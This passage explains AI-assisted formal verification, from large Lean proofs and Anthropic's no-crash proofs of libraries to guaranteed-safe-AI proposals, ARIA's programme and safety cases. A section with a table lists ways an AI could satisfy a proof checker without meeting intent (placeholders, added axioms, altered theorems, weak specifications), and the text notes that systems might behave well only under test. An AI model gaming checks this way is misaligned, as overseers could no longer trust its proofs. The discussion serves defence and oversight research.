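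A reader only has to check the final statement and the assumptions behind it, not the 29,511 theorems that the proof uses. If an intermediate statement is false, the agents waste time on it, but the kernel won't accept a proof of it. The proof uses Lean's three standard axioms and no unproved placeholders, and a separate program confirmed that its final statement matches the one in Mathlib. Anthropic reported all this about its own model, but the proof is public, so anyone with enough computing power can check it.

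In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. He and Claude had written it in 17 million lines of Lean. According to Hindustan Times, the non-profit that develops Lean ran its checker on the code and had "full confidence" in the result.

Mathematicians already knew Wiles's proof when Claude formalised it, but this one was new. In the Associated Press's *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (2026), Rutgers mathematician Alex Kontorovich says that he doesn't understand the proof yet, but that a proof accepted by the computer will very probably convince him too. The theorem's statement also takes more work to check than Fermat's, because it depends on a definition of the Riemann zeta function as well as on whole numbers.

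### The compiled code of 123 libraries

Software rarely comes with a one-line theorem to prove. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), a study with the verification company Theorem, used existing fuzz tests as a substitute. The team included Jason Gross, who also worked on the compact proofs about small transformers.

Google's OSS-Fuzz project tests open-source libraries with fuzz tests, short programs that pass generated data to a library and fail if it crashes. Claude turned these tests into specifications. A fuzz test shows that the library did not crash on the inputs it tried, while a proof of the specification covers every input below a size limit, which EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) gives as 64 MB. The number of possible inputs below that size has more than 150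 million digits.

Claude proved, for 239 entry points in 123 libraries, that the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion (a check that the programmer wrote into the code). The proofs are about the compiled machine code, so they don't rely on the compiler being correct, and integers wrap around in them as they do in the machine. The proof assistant Rocq, formerly called Coq, checked the proofs.

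RBC-Ukraine's *Приховані помилки у ПЗ* puts the total at about 180 million lines of proof, with about 600,000 lines in a typical one. It also reports that Claude found hundreds of bugs, fixed bugs itself and wrote new proofs for the repaired code. The bugs included:

- a counter that could drop below zero during decompression and cause a write outside the permitted memory
- a fault in an image decoder that appears only with an input of almost 64 MB and more than 2 GB of memory
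- a read outside the permitted memory that depends on the order of operations on files
- a vulnerability in libexpat, a widely used XML parser

The image decoder shows why attempting a proof can find bugs that fuzzing misses. Fuzzers mostly try small inputs, because small inputs run faster, and are unlikely to build a 64 MB file with the exact contents that make the decoder fail. A proof has to cover large files too, so the attempt gets stuck at the failing case.

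Anthropic stresses that the verified libraries may still have bugs, since each proof covers only the stated property, inputs and assumptions. The programs are single-threaded and statically linked, meaning that they contain all their library code. They run in a modelled version of Linux on RISC-V, a processor design that is relatively easy to model. Most servers and laptops use other processors, for which a compiler produces different machine code, so these proofs do not carry over to the versions that most people run.

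Other researchers have started verifying programs for the more common x86 processors. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, presents a machine-checked proof about a complete x86 Linux program, including the standard C library code inside it. He believes it is the first published proof of its kind. The proof covers a single program, and experts guided the AI models that helped build it.

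The larger limitation of the Anthropic study is that a decompressor could satisfy its memory-safety property and still return the wrong data, or no data at all. Ruling out memory errors in a library is still valuable, even if nobody has proved anything else about it, because they are among the bugs that attackers use most.

### Results on benchmarks

In the MIT master's thesis *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search*, Yao (2026) tested how well language models write verified code. Each task gives the model a specification in Lean, and the model must write a program and a proof that Lean accepts. GPT-5.4 solved 95.0% of 423 tasks when it could see Lean's errors, search Mathlib and make up to 50 calls.

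Yao also tried splitting the work among several agents. One such design solved more medium-difficulty tasks with fewer tokens, but a single agent working without interruption did better on the hardest tasks. Since the benchmark is nearly saturated, Yao recommends building harder ones from modern code.

Larger examples are consistent with these results. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) reports that a Microsoft team used language models to verify about 50 textbook algorithms and data structures within weeks, producing more than 100,000 lines of proof. The author also mechanised a 7,800-line correctness proof for a compiler in about 96 hours, while a comparable proof had taken several months by hand.

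Yao's tasks supplied the specifications, so the 95% measures only programming and proving. Models do much worse at writing specifications. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, cite a test in which 89.5% of an agent's Lean versions of graduate-level mathematical statements compiled but only 60.5% had the right meaning. About a third of the statements that compiled therefore had the wrong meaning.

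### Does the difficulty move to the specification?

Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, posted that he had asked Claude to formalise one of the company's software packages and got 16 sets of bug fixes from a couple of short prompts. In response, Tolmach and Klaus of Runtime Verification, a software verification company, agree that the bugs are real but argue that such an exercise doesn't show that the code is correct. A checker can't determine whether the formal model matches the program, or whether the theorem expresses what people want.

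A formal model written by an AI system can be wrong without anyone noticing. In the SysMoBench benchmark, researchers asked Claude for a formal model of how the database Etcd implements Raft, a protocol that keeps copies of data consistent. Claude returned essentially the model from the original Raft paper, which passed every check but had little to do with Etcd's code. Formal models written by leading AI systems scored nearly 100% on syntax in this benchmark, but only about 46% on whether they matched the real program.

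Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) describes an experiment by Anthropic that suggests how much depends on knowing the intended behaviour. The test used 21 known logic bugs, in which software breaks a rule it should follow. Claude Mythos 5 wrote informal correctness proofs, which no program checked, and looked for places where the argument failed. It found 8 of the 21 bugs when it had to work out the rules from the source code, and all 21 when the researchers supplied the rules. Some newer models could recall many of the older bugs without seeing any code, so both figures may be too high, and the difference between them is more informative.

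One reply to the objection is that a specification is usually much shorter than the proof, so people can concentrate on reading the specification. Fermat's Last Theorem is an extreme case, with a one-line statement and 13 million lines that people don't need to read. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* describes a more typical case, the formalisation of a cryptographic protocol. Most of the human work went into the statements and definitions, which needed dozens of rounds of review. A full protocol can require people to read a thousand lines of Lean, but Succinct found this significantly easier than checking every argument in the original paper by hand.

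Developers can also reuse specifications. Anthropic got its no-crash properties from existing tests, and the proofs about SP1 use a model of RISC-V that a standards group maintains. If a company replaces an old program with a faster one, the specification can require both to give the same output. This approach works for processors, compilers, file formats and cryptography, where many people need the same behaviour and someone has already defined it precisely.

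It works less well for ordinary applications. Metz, in *Cyber Defence*, reports on companies that want to verify software with AI, including &Truth, whose co-founder Clark Barrett is a Stanford professor and one of the creators of Reluplex. Metz points out that somebody has to specify an application's behaviour before an AI can prove anything about it, and that designers can't anticipate everything that will happen once people use it. The refund function has this problem on a small scale. If a customer asks for 200 and only 100 remains under the limit, the function could pay 100 or nothing, and someone at the company has to choose.

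A person who used to need years of expert work for both the specification and the proof now mainly needs the specification. This is a large gain for anyone who can write one, though easier proofs don't provide a correct specification.

### Satisfying the checker without meeting the intent

An AI rewarded for accepted proofs may learn to get them in ways its users did not want. The table shows how it could do this for the refund function.

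| What the AI does | For the refund function | How to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves a gap in the proof | Writes `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof | List everything the theorem depends on |
| Adds an axiom | Declares that any two numbers add up to at most 1,000 | Allow only Lean's three standard axioms |
| Changes the theorem | Replaces 1,000 with 10,000 | Compare it with a copy that the AI can't edit |
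| Adds an impossible condition | Assumes that the total is below 0 | Ask for an example that meets all the conditions |
| Exploits a weak theorem | Always pays 0 | Run the specification on programs that are deliberately wrong |
| Proves something about a different program | Leaves out the limit on 32-bit integers | Translate the code mechanically, or compare the model and the program on the same inputs |

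A program can carry out the first three checks with near certainty, as Anthropic did for the Fermat proof. These checks are enough if a person wrote the theorem, it expresses the right requirement, and the definitions it uses are also protected from changes. An AI that could redefine `≤` could make the theorem easier to prove without editing it.

The other three problems often arise when the AI also writes the specification. Tolmach and Klaus give an example from *FaithformBench*, a benchmark for translating mathematics into Lean. The task was to translate a step with a planted error, which claims that if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51. The correct value is 9 × 5 = 45. A specialised translation model called Kimina produced a Lean statement in which x is a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, so Lean will accept a proof of the false step. All the specialised models in the test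 made silent changes of this kind, and those best at translating correct statements made them most often.

The error was probably accidental, since it is easy to translate "x" as a natural number by mistake. The result is the same either way, so users need the checks even if they believe the AI is honest.

A second AI can review the specification, but this is only a partial solution. Tolmach and Klaus cite a study in which language models wrote specifications for Verus. Some of these specifications left out assumptions about the input, accepted wrong outputs or rejected correct ones. Other language models, acting as judges, missed a quarter of these failures.

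The remedy for a weak theorem is to add the missing requirement. The company could require that if total + amount ≤ 1000, then `pay total amount` equals the amount, which would rule out a function that always pays 0.

### What this does for the reliability of AI systems

Checked proofs can secure both the software that AI systems write and the software that controls them. The runtime monitors, tool gateways and sandboxes that restrict an agent are ordinary programs with fairly clear requirements, and so are programs that check certificates from neural network verifiers. An AI can write all of these programs and their proofs, and people can rely on the result without trusting the AI, as long as they trust the specification and the proof checker.

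A proof limits an untrusted author only in ways that the specification covers. Suppose an AI writes a file-compression library and proves that it never crashes. The library could still send a copy of every file to an outside server. To rule this out, the specification has to state everything the library may do with the network, which is more work than specifying that it never crashes.

The model's own behaviour remains unproved. If every payment has to go through the verified refund function, the agent can never exceed the limit, whatever prompt it receives. It can still refund the wrong customer or turn down one who should get a refund. Verifying the code that runs the language model wouldn't prevent such mistakes, because they come from the weights.

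## Proposals to prove a whole AI system safe

A verified refund function limits how much an agent can pay out, but it doesn't prevent the agent from causing harm in other ways. Some researchers want proofs that cover those harms too. In the most ambitious version of this idea, a powerful AI system may act on the world only after a checker accepts a proof that the action is safe enough.

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues named the idea in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). They expect such guarantees to become increasingly critical as AI systems begin to add substantially to the risk of catastrophic misuse or to act with some autonomy. The 17 authors include Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark, as well as Jeannette Wing, Sanjit Seshia and Clark Barrett, whose verification work came up earlier.

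The paper's case for proofs starts with the weaknesses of testing. ChatGPT was tested for months before its release, but users got around its safety precautions within a day. A system might also recognise a test and behave well only during tests. The paper compares AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, while the modern rate is below 0.4% per decade, which the paper credits to better theory. This is a good argument for modelling but a weaker one for proofs, since bridge designers also rely on tested materials and generous safety margins.

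### A world model, a specification and a verifier

The proposal has three parts. The *world model* describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect everything else. The *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable, for example as a limit on the probability of a certain harm. The *verifier* produces a guarantee that the AI, or one of its outputs, meets the specification in the world model. In the notation E, M ⊨ P, the world model is E, the specification is P, and the verifier establishes ⊨. The AI can remain a black box.

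These proposals have a broader scope than ordinary verification. The world model should cover every future effect of the AI that matters to the specification, and overestimate the possibilities where it can't be exact. The specification should reflect the risks that society accepts, ideally after public deliberation.

Dalrymple and colleagues grade the options for each part by how much safety they would provide if they worked. The three scales are separate, so a 5 on one isn't equivalent to a 5 on another.

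| Level | World model | Safety specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | Trained black-box simulator | Intuitions of human judges | Ad hoc tests |
| 2 | Machine-learned causal models, tested against human-made ones | Ordinary language that a black-box AI interprets | Standard tests |
| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Hand-written formulas for limited properties | Randomised tests built from templates |
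| 4 | Models proved to be sound abstractions of physical laws | Logic in which neural networks define some concepts | Automated search for failures, using only inputs and outputs |
| 5 | None, because the specification covers all possible worlds | AI-written formulas whose parts people have audited | The same search, using internal states too |
| 6 | | Hand-written formulas for comprehensive properties | A method that would cover every input if it ran forever |
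| 7 | | Everything people want, in every context | Levels 5 and 6 combined |
| 8 | | | Level 7, with a known limit on what a finite run has missed |
| 9 | | | A sound bound on the probability of failure |
| 10 | | | Level 9, with a proof short enough for people to read |

Checking a taxi policy with COOL-MC would score roughly 3 for the world model and 3 for the specification, because an engineer writes both by hand, and roughly 9 for the verifier, because Storm calculates the probability. The refund function is an example of level 5 for the world model. Its theorem mentions only the program's own numbers, so it holds whatever happens outside the program, but a property like "nobody gets hurt" depends on the outside world.

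The paper says that strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above, but its definition of a guaranteed safe system also admits guarantees that hold only in the limit, as at level 6. Such a method may have established very little by the time the system is deployed, so anyone told that a system is "guaranteed safe" should ask for all three levels.

### Tegmark and Omohundro's stronger version

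In 2023 Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro published "Provably Safe Systems: The Only Path to Controllable AGI" (artificial general intelligence). Dalrymple and colleagues, who include both of them, summarize the plan as building *provably compliant systems* from the hardware up. Simple sensors, memory devices and processors would come with physics-based proofs that they meet their specifications, and larger systems would combine these parts and their proofs.

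The proofs begin with hardware because attackers can bypass verified software by interfering with the physics of the machine. In the Rowhammer attack, for example, a program reads some memory cells so often that bits flip in the cells next to them. A proof that treats memory as reliable doesn't cover this. A compliant device would therefore have to detect tampering and erase its secret keys.

Such hardware could also limit AI directly. Tegmark and Omohundro suggest chips that work only in certain places, stop working after a set time or can be switched off remotely. They also propose replacing neural networks with ordinary programs that do the same job and are easier to verify. An AI could write such a program, or interpretability tools could extract the algorithm from a trained network.

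The 2024 paper doesn't repeat the phrase "only path". It accepts that interpretability might allow direct proofs about an AI's policy without a separate world model, and recommends also pursuing methods that need fewer resources, such as testing. This position is more defensible because nobody has shown that every other approach fails.

### Planning an electricity grid

Suppose an AI schedules power stations for a national electricity grid. Every five minutes it looks for the cheapest plan and proposes which stations should run. The grid's frequency has to stay near 50 Hz, because equipment disconnects itself when the frequency falls too far, which can start a blackout.

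When a station fails, the frequency drops until batteries replace the lost power. The rotating machines in the other stations slow this drop. To a good approximation, the drop in hertz is

25 × P × t / E

where P is the lost power in gigawatts, t is the batteries' response time in seconds, and E is the energy stored in the rotating machines in gigawatt-seconds. This formula is a tiny world model. The specification is that the frequency stays at or above 49.5 Hz if any one station fails. The largest station supplies 1 gigawatt and the batteries respond in 1 second. All the figures are invented.

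1. The AI proposes running mostly on wind and solar power, which leaves E at 40. The drop would be 0.625 Hz, so the verifier rejects the plan and returns the failure of the largest station as a counterexample.
2. The AI adds gas turbines, which raises E to 60. The drop is now 0.42 Hz, and the frequency stays above 49.58 Hz.
3. The verifier accepts the plan, and the grid carries it out.

The second plan is safe only if the frequency starts at 50 Hz and E really is 60. If the frequency is already 49.9 Hz when the station fails, it falls to 49.48 Hz and breaks the limit. It also breaks the limit if it starts at 50 Hz but E is 20% lower than the operators believe.

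The remedy is to put ranges in the model. If the proof has to cover any starting frequency of at least 49.9 Hz and any E of at least 80% of the estimate, the estimate has to be at least 78. The guarantee then holds despite both errors, but it requires 30% more stored energy than the second plan, and the extra turbines cost money.

A real world model would also need power lines, voltages, weather, demand, automatic safety switches and the software that carries the plan to the stations. The specification needs more detail too, because it currently lets the AI keep the frequency up by cutting off a town's power. Forbidding all cuts would be too strict, since operators sometimes have to disconnect some customers to save the rest. Someone therefore has to decide which customers take priority. In *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a British funding programme's plan for such work, Ammann suggests limiting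 the probability of harm relative to what would happen if the AI did nothing. Here, doing nothing could mean keeping the previous plan, which may be the worst option after a station fails.

The AI's outputs also have to be narrow, and it is safest to let through only the numbers. If the AI can attach a written explanation for the operators, the text might persuade them to do something that isn't in the plan, and the grid's equations don't model that effect.

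Between plans, a faster controller, which might be a neural network, adjusts the batteries. Ammann doubts that anyone can write down a proof that such a controller keeps a power grid stable. The programme instead favours learned certificates, such as a neural network that serves as a Lyapunov function.

Operators can't simply switch off a grid when the model of it turns out wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore recommend a run-time monitor and a trustworthy backup controller, much as in the Simplex architecture. They also suggest approving the AI's output for a limited time, because a proof about the next five minutes is easier than one about the next year. The proof should then show that the grid ends each period in a state from which the backup can take over.

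### What the objections leave standing

The best-known criticism is Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). Dickson argues that guaranteed safe AI promises far more than the models structural engineers use to calculate forces in buildings and bridges. The main objections are that proofs apply to models rather than the world, that nobody can model the physical and biological world completely, and that the world's initial conditions are unknown.

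The first objection applies to every proof in this field. Dalrymple and colleagues accept it, and reply that any AI safety strategy relies on beliefs about the world that could be wrong. A world model at least makes these beliefs explicit, so regulators and the public can challenge them. This seems right and is probably the best argument for the proposal.

They also show how the guarantee could account for uncertainty about the model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, then a system proved safe for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. The grid's planner takes 105,120 five-minute steps a year. If ε is one in 10,000, the formula guarantees only a 0.003% chance of a safe year. A 99% guarantee needs an ε of about one in ten million. To establish that by observation alone, with 95% confidence, the operators would have to watch the model make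 only correct predictions for about 300 years.

The formula is pessimistic, because most errors in the model wouldn't cause a blackout, and wide ranges make errors rarer. But if ε comes from observation, the guarantee has the same limits as testing, which the proposal was supposed to overcome. The first objection is therefore a reason to avoid the word "guaranteed", but it doesn't refute the method.

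The second objection is strongest in biology. One of Tegmark and Omohundro's examples is a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens. If "certain pathogens" means a list of sequences, this is feasible without a model of the human body, because a program can compare each order with the list. But the proof would not protect against a dangerous sequence that isn't on the list, or against someone who orders two harmless-looking pieces and joins them later.

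Dalrymple and colleagues describe a more ambitious version, in which an AI verifies that, for any sequence, the risk of harmful use stays below a set limit. Its world model would have to relate molecular structure to disease. No existing model does this reliably for arbitrary sequences, let alone well enough to support a proof.

Some proponents answer the objection that the world is too complex to model by pointing out that, in many of the most worrying scenarios, an AI carries out complicated plans very reliably. They argue that if the world is predictable enough for that, it is predictable enough to model.

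This reply is weaker than it looks because someone who wants to cause harm needs only one plan that works and can often try several, while a verifier has to bound all the effects a proposed plan might have, including unintended ones. An AI's predictions may also be encoded in its weights in a form that helps it act but can't be used in a proof.

The paper suggests handling human behaviour by listing a set of possible actions for each person and proving safety for all of them, much as a model checker treats a language model as an oracle that may choose any step. This could work for the grid, because the wiring limits how much power each building can draw. It is harder for a chatbot's advice, since a user can do almost anything with it. If the set includes everything the user might do, the verifier can prove almost nothing, but a smaller set may leave out the harmful case.

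Unknown initial conditions are a separate problem, because they would remain even if the theory were perfect. Dalrymple and colleagues concede in a footnote that physics alone can't determine, for example, whether a molecule is toxic to humans, since this depends on facts about human cells. They propose inferring the missing facts from data and allowing generously for uncertainty. On the grid, this means measuring a few quantities and running more turbines. For a new drug, the unknowns include the state of every patient's body, and an allowance wide enough to cover them all would probably rule out the drug.

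In a comment on Dickson's post, Omohundro replies that engineers should design systems so that their safety can be verified. Engineers only have to verify the programs they choose to build, so they don't need to solve the halting problem, which critics of software verification often bring up. The halting problem is that no program can decide for every other program whether it will ever stop. Omohundro expects the move to provably safe technology to be very hard, possibly with loss of life, but thinks stronger adversaries will make it necessary.

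This reply works for processors, operating systems and perhaps much of a power grid. It doesn't work for immune systems or public opinion, because nobody can redesign them. The second and third objections therefore seem decisive against proving that an AI will never contribute to a pandemic or manipulate a population, two of the outcomes the proposal's supporters most want to prevent. For engineered systems with known physics, these objections mostly add work.

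Optimisation makes any gap between model and reality more dangerous. A human planner might keep 90 gigawatt-seconds of stored energy on the grid out of habit. An AI that minimises cost will settle at 78, the lowest value the verifier accepts, which leaves no margin for errors beyond the 20% allowance. Dalrymple and colleagues raise this problem for specifications, citing Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. They conclude that a specification for a system that plans well may have to be highly accurate.

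### The British programme changes course

The largest test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) that started in mid-2024 and is due to end in late 2027. Dalrymple worked at ARIA when the 2024 paper appeared, and Ammann, another of its authors, now directs the programme. ARIA's *Mathematics for Safe AI* lists Tegmark and Omohundro's paper among its influences.

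The original plan of early 2024 aimed to show that the most advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees, and then to use this success to build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only through a *gatekeeper*. A gatekeeper is a verified component that lets an action through if it meets the specification.

Ammann's revised plan of May 2026 drops the second goal as a main aim because timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely. The programme now concentrates on making society more resilient, beginning with cybersecurity. It also cancelled its machine-learning part and redirected the £18 million set aside for it from adapting AI models to tools for modelling and proof. Ammann says this is because AI in general had improved faster than expected.

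Moving the £18 million is partly a sign of success, since general-purpose models now write proofs well enough that a specialised one is less necessary. Giving up on early agreement is a setback for the proposal that powerful AI should act only with a proof. A gatekeeper restricts only the systems whose developers install it, so the proposal needs either a law or an agreement among competitors.

The 2024 paper suggested that proofs could make agreement easier. It noted that some nuclear treaties succeeded because each side could check the other's activities, and said a proof certificate would let a rival check an AI system without trusting its developer. But a rival could verify the proof and still not know whether it applies to the system that is actually running. Ammann now lists this among the programme's open problems, along with how to involve the people affected in deciding which risks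 are acceptable.

The programme assumes that nobody has to blindly trust the AI that does the proving, because a checker examines its work. But Ammann writes that how much AI can help depends on how aligned and reliable it is, and asks whether the leading models will remain reasonably steerable until 2030. The worry is sensible because a proof checker can't catch the subtly wrong specifications that AI systems sometimes write.

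The case for starting with cybersecurity rests on HACMS, an earlier programme run by the US defence research agency DARPA. Its verified components, which included seL4, the small core of an operating system, withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real vehicles, including a crewed helicopter. But the work of proving grew too fast as systems got larger, which AI might change.

Keystone, one of the projects that ARIA funded in 2026, involves Imperial College London and EPFL in Switzerland. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) describes the project's aim as building software that runs language models for many customers at once, with machine-checked proofs that the software works correctly. A fault in this software could let one customer interfere with another whose queries are on the same processor, or cut off a service that governments and businesses depend on.

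Other proposals also focus on verifying components. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposes data centres with fixed software, limited connections and formally verified components for the most sensitive uses of AI. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) ranks formal verification ninth in importance on its research agenda, and predicts that it will secure a large share of vulnerable components but not remove all risk. Idaho National Laboratory's *Grounded Reasoning and Artificial Intelligence for National Security (GRAINS) Workshop Breakout Questions* (2026) comes closer to the aim of proving a whole system safe. It describes formal methods as a potential source of guaranteed boundaries on AI in critical infrastructure.

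Keystone needs a model of processors, memory and customers' requests, all of which people designed. Dickson's objections don't rule out this kind of world model. If the project succeeds, customers will be able to rely on a proof that the AI model's answers to them don't depend on anyone else's queries, but the proof won't cover whether those answers are safe to act on.

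## Judging a claim that an AI system has been verified

Few people who rely on a proof will ever read it. A customer of a system like Keystone will probably see only a phrase such as "formally verified" in a contract or on a website. Seven questions help to establish what the phrase means:

1. Which property did the verifier prove? Ask for the formula as well as the English sentence, because the formula is often narrower.
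2. For which inputs does the property hold? A robustness proof covers the neighbourhood of one image, so ask how many images and what distance.
3. What is the proof about? It could be a network, a model of the whole system, a trained policy, source code or a compiled program.
4. What does the proof assume about the environment? This includes sensor errors, the behaviour of other people and machines, and the routes by which the system can act.
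5. Which tool produced the verdict? Ask whether it is sound, and whether it accounts for rounding on the deployed machine.
6. Who checked the result independently? A certificate that a separate program accepts is the best answer. Agreement between two verifiers is weaker, because both may make the same simplification.
7. Is the deployed version the one that the tool verified? A developer can publish a hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file, so that others can compare the verified file with the running one.

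If nobody can answer a question about a verification claim, it is safest to assume the least favourable answer. For example, a robustness claim that doesn't say how far the input can be changed may hold only for changes too small to matter.

It also helps to ask for the results that weren't proofs. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023) notes that a formal method can return a proof, a counterexample or an inconclusive result. Suppose a developer runs a verifier on 1,000 images and gets 600 proofs, 250 counterexamples and 150 time-outs. The developer could truthfully say, "We applied formal verification to 1,000 images," but a customer could easily take that to mean 1,000 proofs.

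### Two claims side by side

The first claim is that an ACAS Xu network satisfies property 3, which means it never outputs "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is close, directly ahead and approaching. The second is an invented vendor's statement, "Our agent is mathematically proved to stay within its rules." AWS has said something close to this about Greenlight. The vendor's statement doesn't contain answers to any of the seven questions, so the table gives the most likely answers for a product that checks tool calls at a gateway.

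| | ACAS Xu network | Vendor's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Property | "Clear of conflict" never has the best score | Unstated; "its rules" could mean one spending limit or a whole policy |
| Inputs | One range for each of the five inputs | Probably every tool call that reaches the gateway |
| Object | One network file | Probably the access rules, and not the language model |
| Environment | No model needed, since the property concerns one calculation | Every action passes through the gateway, and the records it reads are true |
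| Tool | Several named verifiers | Unstated, probably an SMT solver |
| Independent check | Several competing tools agree, but without certificates | Unstated |
| Deployed version | The verified file is public, but an aircraft might run a converted copy | Unknown; someone may edit the rules or add a tool at any time |
| What it establishes | The network raises an alarm throughout the stated region | The gateway blocks the calls that the formal rules forbid |
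| What it omits | Whether the alarm is early enough, and what happens outside the region | Harm that the rules allow, wrong rules, and actions that bypass the gateway |

The ACAS Xu claim is precise, but Property 3 covers only about one part in 40 million of the network's input range by volume. Dangerous situations are rare, so this may still be the right region to check. But "the network is verified" would be a poor summary of the proof.

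The vendor's proof may well matter more to its customers, because a limit on every refund is worth having, but they can't tell from the sentence that this is what they are getting. A better version would be: "The solver Z3 proved that version 12 of our rules rejects every refund of 200 or more that lacks an approval record. This assumes that all refunds go through the gateway and that the agent can't write approval records." This version is longer and less impressive, but a customer's engineer could check both assumptions in an afternoon.

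The longer version also doesn't mention the agent's own behaviour. *Accountable partial understanding* describes an agent as a changing arrangement of model, tools, data, authority, context and human oversight. A proof about "the agent" would have to hold all of these constant, and few vendors could do that for a product they update every week. The paper also recommends naming a responsible person or organisation and keeping a visible list of what remains unknown. A contract could reasonably require both.

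For a network inside a machine, the hardest question can be how to show that the optimised version still matches the one that was checked. François Terrier raises this question in *No Trust without regulation!* (2023), noting that engineers still have to optimise the network's code, link it to special libraries and run it on hardware that can fail. Terrier directs research programmes at the French institute CEA List, which develops the CAISAR platform.

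Even if the correct file is loaded, hardware faults can change the weights in memory. In the standard 32-bit floating-point format, flipping a single bit can turn a weight of 0.5 into about 1.7 × 10³⁸. One study that Newcomb and Ochoa reviewed simulates such faults in a collision-avoidance network and uses the verifier Marabou to find which safety properties then fail.

### Where a proof fits in a safety case

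A *safety case* is a documented argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Aviation, rail and nuclear engineers have long written them. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual structure, which breaks one main claim into smaller claims and links each to its evidence by an argument. Formal methods are one of the paper's seven families of evidence, and others include experiments, expert judgement and data from operation.

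Suppose the main claim is that a drone with an ACAS Xu network is acceptably unlikely to hit another aircraft. A simplified case might look like this:

| Smaller claim | Main evidence |
|---|---|
| The sensors locate other aircraft within a stated error | Flight tests and maintenance records |
| The network advises a turn throughout each listed dangerous region | Proof |
| The list of dangerous regions is complete | Simulation and the judgement of pilots and engineers |
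| The drone runs the network that the tool verified | Configuration records and hashes |
| The drone turns as advised, and in time | Flight tests, or a proof about a model of its motion |
| The remaining risk is acceptable | The regulator's judgement |

The proof supports one row completely and perhaps part of another. Its value to the whole case depends on how much doubt there was about that row. Suppose the sensors mislead the network in at most 100 encounters per million, and the other aircraft does something unforeseen in at most another 100. Engineers have also simulated 1.5 million encounters without a network error, which puts its error rate below about 2 per million with 95% confidence. Without a proof, the three add up to 202 per million. A proof that the network never errs would reduce this to 200. (All these figures are invented.)

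On those numbers, the engineers should work on the sensors next. But the 2 per million figure is valid only if the simulated encounters resemble real ones, and the proof doesn't depend on that. If real traffic contains situations the simulator rarely produces, the network's true error rate could be much higher, which would make the proof much more valuable.

According to Lee and colleagues, proofs have an established place in traditional safety cases because the same input always produces the same output and engineers freeze aircraft software after certification. AI products often lack this stability. Many companies build on a language model that another firm maintains and may change without notice, and such a change can invalidate earlier evidence about the product.

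A proof about a gateway's rules still holds after such a change, but the company has to rerun its tests of whether the agent picks the right customer. A new tool can invalidate both the proof and the tests. A useful safety case therefore records which changes make each piece of evidence out of date. Lee and colleagues propose that an independent body check each version of the case and that a registry keep the approved ones, but this is not current practice.

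Even with better proofs, people still have to choose which property to verify and how much risk is acceptable, and experts may disagree about both. The ISO/IEC standard acknowledges that they may disagree about a property it calls *relevance*, which asks whether a network relies on sensible inputs, such as the wheels when it recognises a car. It suggests that a voting system could settle such disputes, but a claim that rests on a vote shouldn't be presented as mathematically proved.

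### What regulators and standards bodies ask for

None of the rules and standards described here requires a formal proof for a neural network. They either treat it as one acceptable type of evidence or don't mention it.

Aviation is the furthest along. The ForMuLA project by EASA and Collins Aerospace concluded that formal methods can help meet some of the objectives in EASA's main guidance on machine learning, *Artificial Intelligence Concept Paper Issue 2*. These objectives concern a model's stability, its robustness and whether it behaves as intended. The guidance covers systems that assist people or work in a team with them. The project's network estimates bearing life and only informs maintenance on the ground, which is a sensible first use but very different from steering an aircraft.

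In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, EASA lists the broader evidence it expects, including defined requirements, verification, robustness testing, performance monitoring, control over which version is in use, and a link to the aircraft's safety assessment. The system has to work safely within a declared operational domain, the conditions for which its developer designed it. Most of the seven questions have a counterpart in this list, and a proof would answer only some of those questions.

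Binding rules are still in preparation. EASA has proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act, beginning with the areas of aviation that the Act names. EASA's terms of reference list regulations on pilots, air traffic controllers, air taxis and aerodromes, so the changes could reach well beyond the cockpit. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reported in September that the agency was moving toward separate requirements for each domain.

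The most directly relevant standard is ISO/IEC 24029-2, the 2023 document on formal methods quoted above. It requires anyone who claims that a network is stable to define the set of inputs, the set of outputs and the property. The claim must hold for the whole set of inputs, not just the training or validation data. This is stricter than much published work, which proves robustness only around sampled test images.

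The standard also allows two networks to be compared only if they do the same task and are judged on the same inputs against the same objective. A classifier with 66% certified accuracy at a perturbation radius of 2/255 can't be ranked against one with 35% at 8/255. For claims about a system that acts over many steps, the standard requires a model of the environment.

The standard's main weakness is that it leaves the thresholds to the user. A company could choose a tiny distance, prove robustness at that distance and correctly state that it followed the method. The standard also defines model checking as the "formal expression of a theory", which is not what people in the field mean by it, and describes formal methods as applicable to all types of neural network even though it notes that they may not scale.

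The series has two other parts. ISO/IEC's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2021) surveys ways to assess robustness. Part 3, on statistical methods, is still a draft, and voting on it closed on 28 April 2026, according to the Serbian standards catalogue. Part 3 may prove more useful than Part 2 for large language models, since strict proofs don't yet work for them.

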